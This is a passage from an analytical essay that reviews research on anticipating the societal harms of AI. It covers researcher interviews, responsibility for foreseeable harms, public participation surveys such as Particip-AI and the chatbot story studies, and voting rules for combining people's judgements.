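Do and colleagues compare their interviews with five causes of unanticipated consequences that the sociologist Robert Merton listed in 1936. The two that fit especially well are ignorance and the "imperious immediacy of interest", Merton's term for wanting the immediate result so much that you don't consider what else might follow.

There is plenty of evidence that researchers are ignorant about the societal effects of their work. Of the 25 people Deng and colleagues interviewed, 23 confused those effects with the ethics of carrying out research, such as protecting participants' privacy. Even specialists in responsible AI made this mistake. Two other interviewees, a computational biologist and a virtual reality researcher, thought they had nothing to assess because governments or company lawyers would prevent deliberate misuse of their work. Within the same one-hour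 session, the template prompted both to think of ways people could misuse it by accident.

But researchers who foresee harm may still keep quiet, and a set of cards wouldn't solve that. A computer vision researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm considered how people, especially users under 18, might misuse it. The researcher was new to the job and kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" when the manager was so enthusiastic. Another researcher said that layoffs among colleagues who worked on AI ethics had discouraged people from telling their managers about possible harms.

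A team also has a reason not to look for serious problems if it knows that finding one would delay its launch. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States, calls harms missed in this way "willfully unforeseen". It distinguishes harms that nobody foresaw from harms that nobody could have foreseen, and argues that people are responsible for what they should have foreseen, even if they didn't.

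This distinction is useful but less sharp than it sounds. Bliss and colleagues mention that self-driving cars may use less energy per mile but lead people to travel further. Suppose each car emits 20 per cent less per mile. If people drive 20 per cent further, total emissions fall to 96 per cent of their previous level (0.8 × 1.2), but if they drive 30 per cent further, emissions rise to 104 per cent (0.8 × 1.3). An engineer can foresee that emissions might rise, but not whether they will. The engineer's responsibility is then probably to warn people and check the mileage later, since analysis beforehand would not have given the answer.

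It is also easy to say after an accident that a thorough analysis would have predicted it. The white paper cites automated hiring systems that turned out to be sexist and racist, but doesn't specify how much analysis would have revealed this in advance. Judging developers by how they tried to anticipate harm, as Katzman, Dillahunt and Green propose, would at least give a regulator something to examine besides the outcome.

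Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock are more suspicious of the phrase "unintended consequences". As Do and colleagues report their argument, people who use it often avoid responsibility for results that were foreseeable. The phrase implies that the problem was too difficult or messy for anyone to have dealt with earlier. Parvin and Pollock call this "a defensive and dismissive strategy".

Part of the trouble is that "unintended" and "unanticipated" mean different things. A factory owner who knows that waste will kill the fish downstream doesn't intend to kill them, but does anticipate it. One academic whom Do and colleagues interviewed had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said "that is kind of why they were funding us". If so, the funder probably intended that consequence, even if the researcher didn't.

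The word "unintended" is still worth keeping because most people, and often the law, judge someone who sets out to injure others more harshly than someone who accepts injury as a side effect. Parvin and Pollock's objection is strongest against people who argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm because they didn't intend it.

The white paper is open to a version of this criticism. It assumes that very few harms from technology are deliberate, and that the vast majority come from a failure to recognise and respond to them before release. But the people who recognise a harm may not be the people who respond to it. The junior researcher foresaw that the face-swapping algorithm could harm a teenager. If it later had, the company could still have said truthfully that it had not intended the harm, and the manager could have said truthfully that nobody had raised the issue.

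### Who can act on a warning?

In many companies, the person who foresees a harm doesn't control the product. Many of the researchers who spoke to Deng and colleagues thought product teams should be responsible for preventing harm, because those teams decide how to use the research. This may sometimes be an excuse, but some researchers lacked the information to do more. One worked on accessible mobile apps at a company where non-disclosure agreements between teams kept researchers from learning whether anyone would adopt their work. Another wanted to sit in on the early meetings about a recommendation system so they could point out possible harms.

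Product teams may not wait for a warning either. One researcher studied the limitations of models for describing images, but by the time the paper came out, the product team had already built the models into new features to meet its quarterly target. In another case, developers did not follow a group's guidelines on facial recognition because they reported to a general manager outside the research division and nobody rewarded them for following the advice. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design, though a loss of public trust may be harder to repair than such an error.

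Conference reviewers have some authority, but they use it when the research is over, and a funder can act sooner. At Stanford, researchers applying for certain grants have to reflect on a project's ethical and social risks before they can receive the money. This gives them a reason to do it while they can still change the plan, and someone else has to read their reflections.

Deng and colleagues suggest that companies recognise this work in job descriptions and performance reviews. An employee could then spend an afternoon on the template without neglecting the rest of the job. This would do less to give employees authority, because a company can pay people to list harms and then ignore the list. Deng and colleagues also warn that some firms may use their template to look responsible without changing anything.

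One expert they consulted said that impact assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers knew that their managers and some senior executives would read them. Executives can delay a launch or pay for a safer design, so it makes sense to write more carefully for them. But they can also decide who gets promoted, so the junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm might have written a more polished assessment for them and still left out the part about children.

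## Does asking the public settle whose future counts?

An executive who reads an impact assessment has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but most of the people who would suffer it have no say. If anticipating harm involves value judgements, perhaps the people affected should make them.

Developers have reason to ask the public because the public may know things they don't, and also because asking can make a decision more legitimate. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that a democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed a principle for AI, not only that somebody can justify it. Similarly, a hospital that imposes a rule on its patients without asking them may treat them badly even if the rule is sensible.

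### With the technology and without it

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited from five ethnic categories and two age groups to get a variety of opinions.

Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembled the generative AI of the time, and "Tech-X 10", an imagined version five to ten years ahead with expert-level knowledge. They suggested tasks for both and chose the one they thought the technology would change most. They then described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if someone misused it and the harm if it worked badly, and rated the size of each effect. They did the same for the harms and benefits if nobody ever used AI for the task. Finally, they said whether developers should build the application, and 83 per cent said yes.

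Mun and colleagues asked about not developing the application because they didn't want to treat new technology as inevitable. To answer, people also have to state their baseline. Two participants who considered AI that would help people buy groceries both saw that people without it would lack help with a dull task. The one who wanted the application thought that doing without it would make people less reliant on technology, while the one who opposed it thought people would have to "go outside and interact in society".

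About 43 per cent of participants mentioned human growth as a benefit of doing without their application, for example because people would learn skills or depend less on technology. About 17 per cent saw no harm in doing without it.

The team then estimated how strongly each rating was associated with the final verdict, holding the other ratings constant. The harms of not developing the application had the largest coefficient, 0.27, followed by the benefits of not developing it at −0.20 and the benefits of developing it at 0.16. The coefficients for the two kinds of harm from developing it, −0.08 for misuse and −0.12 for poor performance, were not statistically significant. People who saw more harm in going without an application tended to want it developed, but how much harm they expected from developing it did little to predict their verdict.

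This doesn't show that the extra questions changed anybody's mind. The team asked for a verdict on each application only once, at the end, and had no comparison group that skipped the questions about doing without the application. General attitudes to AI could also explain part of the pattern. Among the participants who rejected their own application, 55 per cent had said at the start that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14 per cent of the whole sample. The ranking of the coefficients is also uncertain. Their standard errors are about 0.07, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

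The wording of the last question may also have affected the answers. In the paper's summary of the survey, the question refers back to the benefits and harms of the application and the harms of not developing it, but not to the benefits of not developing it. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that wording and order could have had an effect. They could test this by randomly varying the wording of the last question and giving only half of a new sample the questions about doing without the technology.

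### Stories about a chatbot

In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked participants in the United States to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about how personal chatbots had affected users or society. Participants then explained why those effects mattered to them. The team kept 106 stories after removing those that were off topic or probably written by AI.

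| Effect in the story | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| On individuals | 47 stories | 40 stories |
| On society | 5 stories | 26 stories |

The good effects on individuals included confidence, companionship and saved time, while the bad ones included isolation and the loss of skills such as critical thinking. For society, participants feared unemployment, misinformation and the power of a few large companies. Most worried more about people relying too much on chatbots than about chatbots malfunctioning.

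White participants described bad effects more often than other participants (59 per cent against 44 per cent). This surprised the team, since other research has found that AI can discriminate against people of colour. People who had at least sometimes experienced discrimination described good effects less often than those who rarely or never had (39 per cent against 51 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

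The racial difference is weak evidence too. The team tested nine characteristics against both good and bad effects, making 18 tests. At the 5 per cent level, about one of these should look significant by chance, and one did. Kieslich and colleagues call these results exploratory and suggest follow-up interviews.

### Where groups disagree

The chatbot study included no specialists to compare with the public, but the same three researchers had made such a comparison the year before. For *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), 35 news consumers, 41 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 technology developers in the European Union wrote stories about how generative AI could harm the news.

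All three groups foresaw job losses, errors and fake news. Mainly consumers wrote about harm to people's well-being, and they also wrote the most about whether anyone could still trust the news. Content creators wrote more about the quality of journalism, and mainly developers raised security problems such as hacking. The researchers' instructions probably explain some of these differences. Each participant was told to choose a main character from their own group, and a story about a reader is more likely to describe a reader's distress.

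A survey with fixed questions allows a more direct comparison. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate short statements such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person saw 15 of the 71 statements.

| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | Experts | Public |
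|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky for me personally | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Good overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts also gave usefulness about three times as much weight as risk in their overall judgements, while the public gave it about twice as much. Suppose an expert and a member of the public agree that a new feature makes an application 20 points more useful and 50 points riskier. With the experts' average weights, the overall rating rises by about 3 points (0.623 × 20 − 0.195 × 50). With the public's average weights, it falls by about 4 points (0.703 × 20 − 0.361 × 50).

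Expertise may not have caused this difference. The experts were mostly men and had a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was about half women and had a median age of 51.

### Matching harms to their causes

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wanted to make the public's answers more useful to developers, so they asked which harms people expect from which biases. Here, a bias is a flaw that enters an AI system during its development or use. For example, representation bias arises when the training data leave out part of the population. A developer who knows what harm people expect from this can examine the data before building the system.

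The team used ChatGPT to write short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring. Each scenario contained one of five biases and put the reader in a role, such as patient, developer or hospital. The team recruited 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computing and other technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. The team also had ChatGPT answer the same questions and pooled its answers with the students'.

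For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common answer, or tied for it, whichever bias the scenario contained. For job applicants, the answers centred on lost opportunities. Answers varied most clearly with the type of bias when the question was about marginalised groups of patients (p = 0.001). The usual answer for those groups was stereotyping, but it was alienation for evaluation bias, which arises when developers test a system on unrepresentative data.

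The evidence for the other positions was weaker. Each scenario had only about 16 responses, and the team used a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent without correcting for the number of tests. The results also describe what students expect, not what biased systems do. Presumably all the students have been patients, but few have run a hospital. Tantalaki and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with people who hold the positions in the scenarios.

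### Somebody else's questions

The students in ECHO couldn't choose harms to society, such as deeper inequality or damage to the environment. The team left these off the list because they are hard to trace to a particular design decision. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to help developers, but a student who thought inequality was the main danger of automated hiring had no way to say so. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, where participants could write what they liked, about a quarter described harm to society.

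A defender of public participation can therefore recommend open-ended questions, which can turn up concerns that no researcher would have put on a list. One participant in the chatbot study thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another thought they could help people with ADHD. The researchers suggest following up these rare answers with the relevant groups, such as religious communities.

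Open questions also let people raise objections that a rating of harm would miss. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues later surveyed 197 people on whether developers should build AI for various uses, including an AI lawyer and an AI primary school teacher (*Diverse Perspectives on AI*, 2025). Participants appealed to rules, such as the rule that some work needs a human being, more often when they rejected a use than when they accepted it.

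But researchers still choose the subject and have to sort the answers. For *Particip-AI*, three researchers drew up categories from about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4 applied them to the rest. In the chatbot study, the team asked for believable and plausible stories set five years ahead, so a participant who worried mainly about the world in 2100 couldn't write about it without ignoring the instructions. The team also paid a bonus for the stories it judged best.

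### People who cannot answer

All the participants in these two American studies had internet access and an account on a survey website, and the chatbot study required fluent English. Both teams recognise that this excludes some of the people AI will affect. Face-to-face workshops could reach some of them, but feminist designers have found that workshops can exclude people too.

Participants in *Particip-AI* seldom mentioned environmental harm or the treatment of people who label training data, although experts discuss both. Many of the people who would be harmed live in other countries or have not been born yet. This could be a coincidence, or participants could have known less about these problems, but people may also find it easier to foresee harm to someone like themselves.

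Better recruitment can't include people who don't exist yet. One participant in the chatbot study predicted that isolation would lower the birth rate. If that is right, a decision about chatbots would affect who is born, and nobody could ask the people who were never born. Someone alive today has to speak for future people and decide how much their interests count, without ever hearing their objections.

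Consulting people repeatedly would help with part of this problem, because children could answer for themselves once they grow up. It would also let people update their views as the technology changes, and much of the description of "Tech-X 10" already fits the leading AI systems of 2026. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) draws on the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau to argue that a collective decision is legitimate because people keep recommitting themselves to it. On this view, one survey would not be enough, however good it was.

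Repeating a consultation works best for decisions that people can reverse. Suppose hospitals stop training radiologists because software can read scans. If the next generation would rather have human radiologists, there may be nobody left to train new ones. The studies described here each consulted their participants only once, so they can't show how much people's judgements would change.

### From many answers to one decision

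Even if everyone affected could answer, they would disagree, and somebody would need a rule for combining their answers. Suppose a hospital asks 100 patients whether it should let diagnostic software work alone, use the software only when a doctor checks the results, or not use it.

| Patients | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Software alone | Doctor checks | No software |
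| 35 | No software | Doctor checks | Software alone |
| 25 | Doctor checks | No software | Software alone |

Three reasonable ways of counting the votes give three different answers. If the option with the most first choices wins, the hospital uses "software alone". If the hospital drops the option with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off, the 25 patients who wanted a doctor to check switch to "no software", which wins by 60 to 40. If the hospital compares the options in pairs, "doctor checks" wins, beating "software alone" by 60 to 40 and "no software" by 65 to 35.

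The patients could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for counting that vote. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites Seth Baum's argument that social choice, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, can't by itself settle which rule to use, whose views count, or how to measure them.

A society can lower the stakes by ruling out some options instead of choosing a single winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies rules that exclude only the options a society finds indefensible. For example, the hospital could exclude any option that more than half the patients ranked last. That would rule out software working alone, which 60 patients ranked last. But somebody has to choose the limit, and a limit of a third would also rule out having no software, which 40 ranked last.

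The hospital could also publish the full range of answers instead of averaging them. Tantalaki and colleagues publish both a summary and the full results. Their short table shows the harms that at least half the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half, and their full table gives the count for every harm. A rare answer can point to a severe harm that most people overlooked, but it can also be a mistake, as when some students chose violence for scenarios that contained none. Readers therefore need to see the reasons as well as the counts.

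Openness about the rule matters too. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that a transparent process lets people see how much weight their values received, though it calls resolving conflicts between values a significant challenge. If the hospital published the patients' rankings, the 35 who wanted no software could see that they lost because of the particular rule used and could argue for another, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to switch the software on.

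### What participation leaves to others

Asking the public makes it harder for a hospital or a company to present its own weighting of risks as the only reasonable one. It also reveals harms the organisation might have missed and gives people who disagree with the decision something to cite. Even an imperfect sample helps, since the usual alternative is a few employees guessing what the public wants.

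Asking the public doesn't make the resulting judgement right. *Beyond Personhood* separates people's continuing participation from whether the process leads to good decisions. A majority of patients might vote to accept diagnostic software that performs badly for a small ethnic group, but the vote wouldn't make the missed diagnoses less harmful. The hospital would also need a trial to find out how many diagnoses the software misses, since a vote can't establish that.

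People may also want a product for themselves while fearing what it will do to society. Kieslich and colleagues see this conflict in their stories, though their counts don't show that the same participants held both views. If many people do hold both, each of them could reasonably use a chatbot to save time, even if they would all prefer that fewer people relied on one. The researchers ask who will invest in addressing the harm to society. A survey can show that people want this done, but a legislature or a company would have to pay for it.
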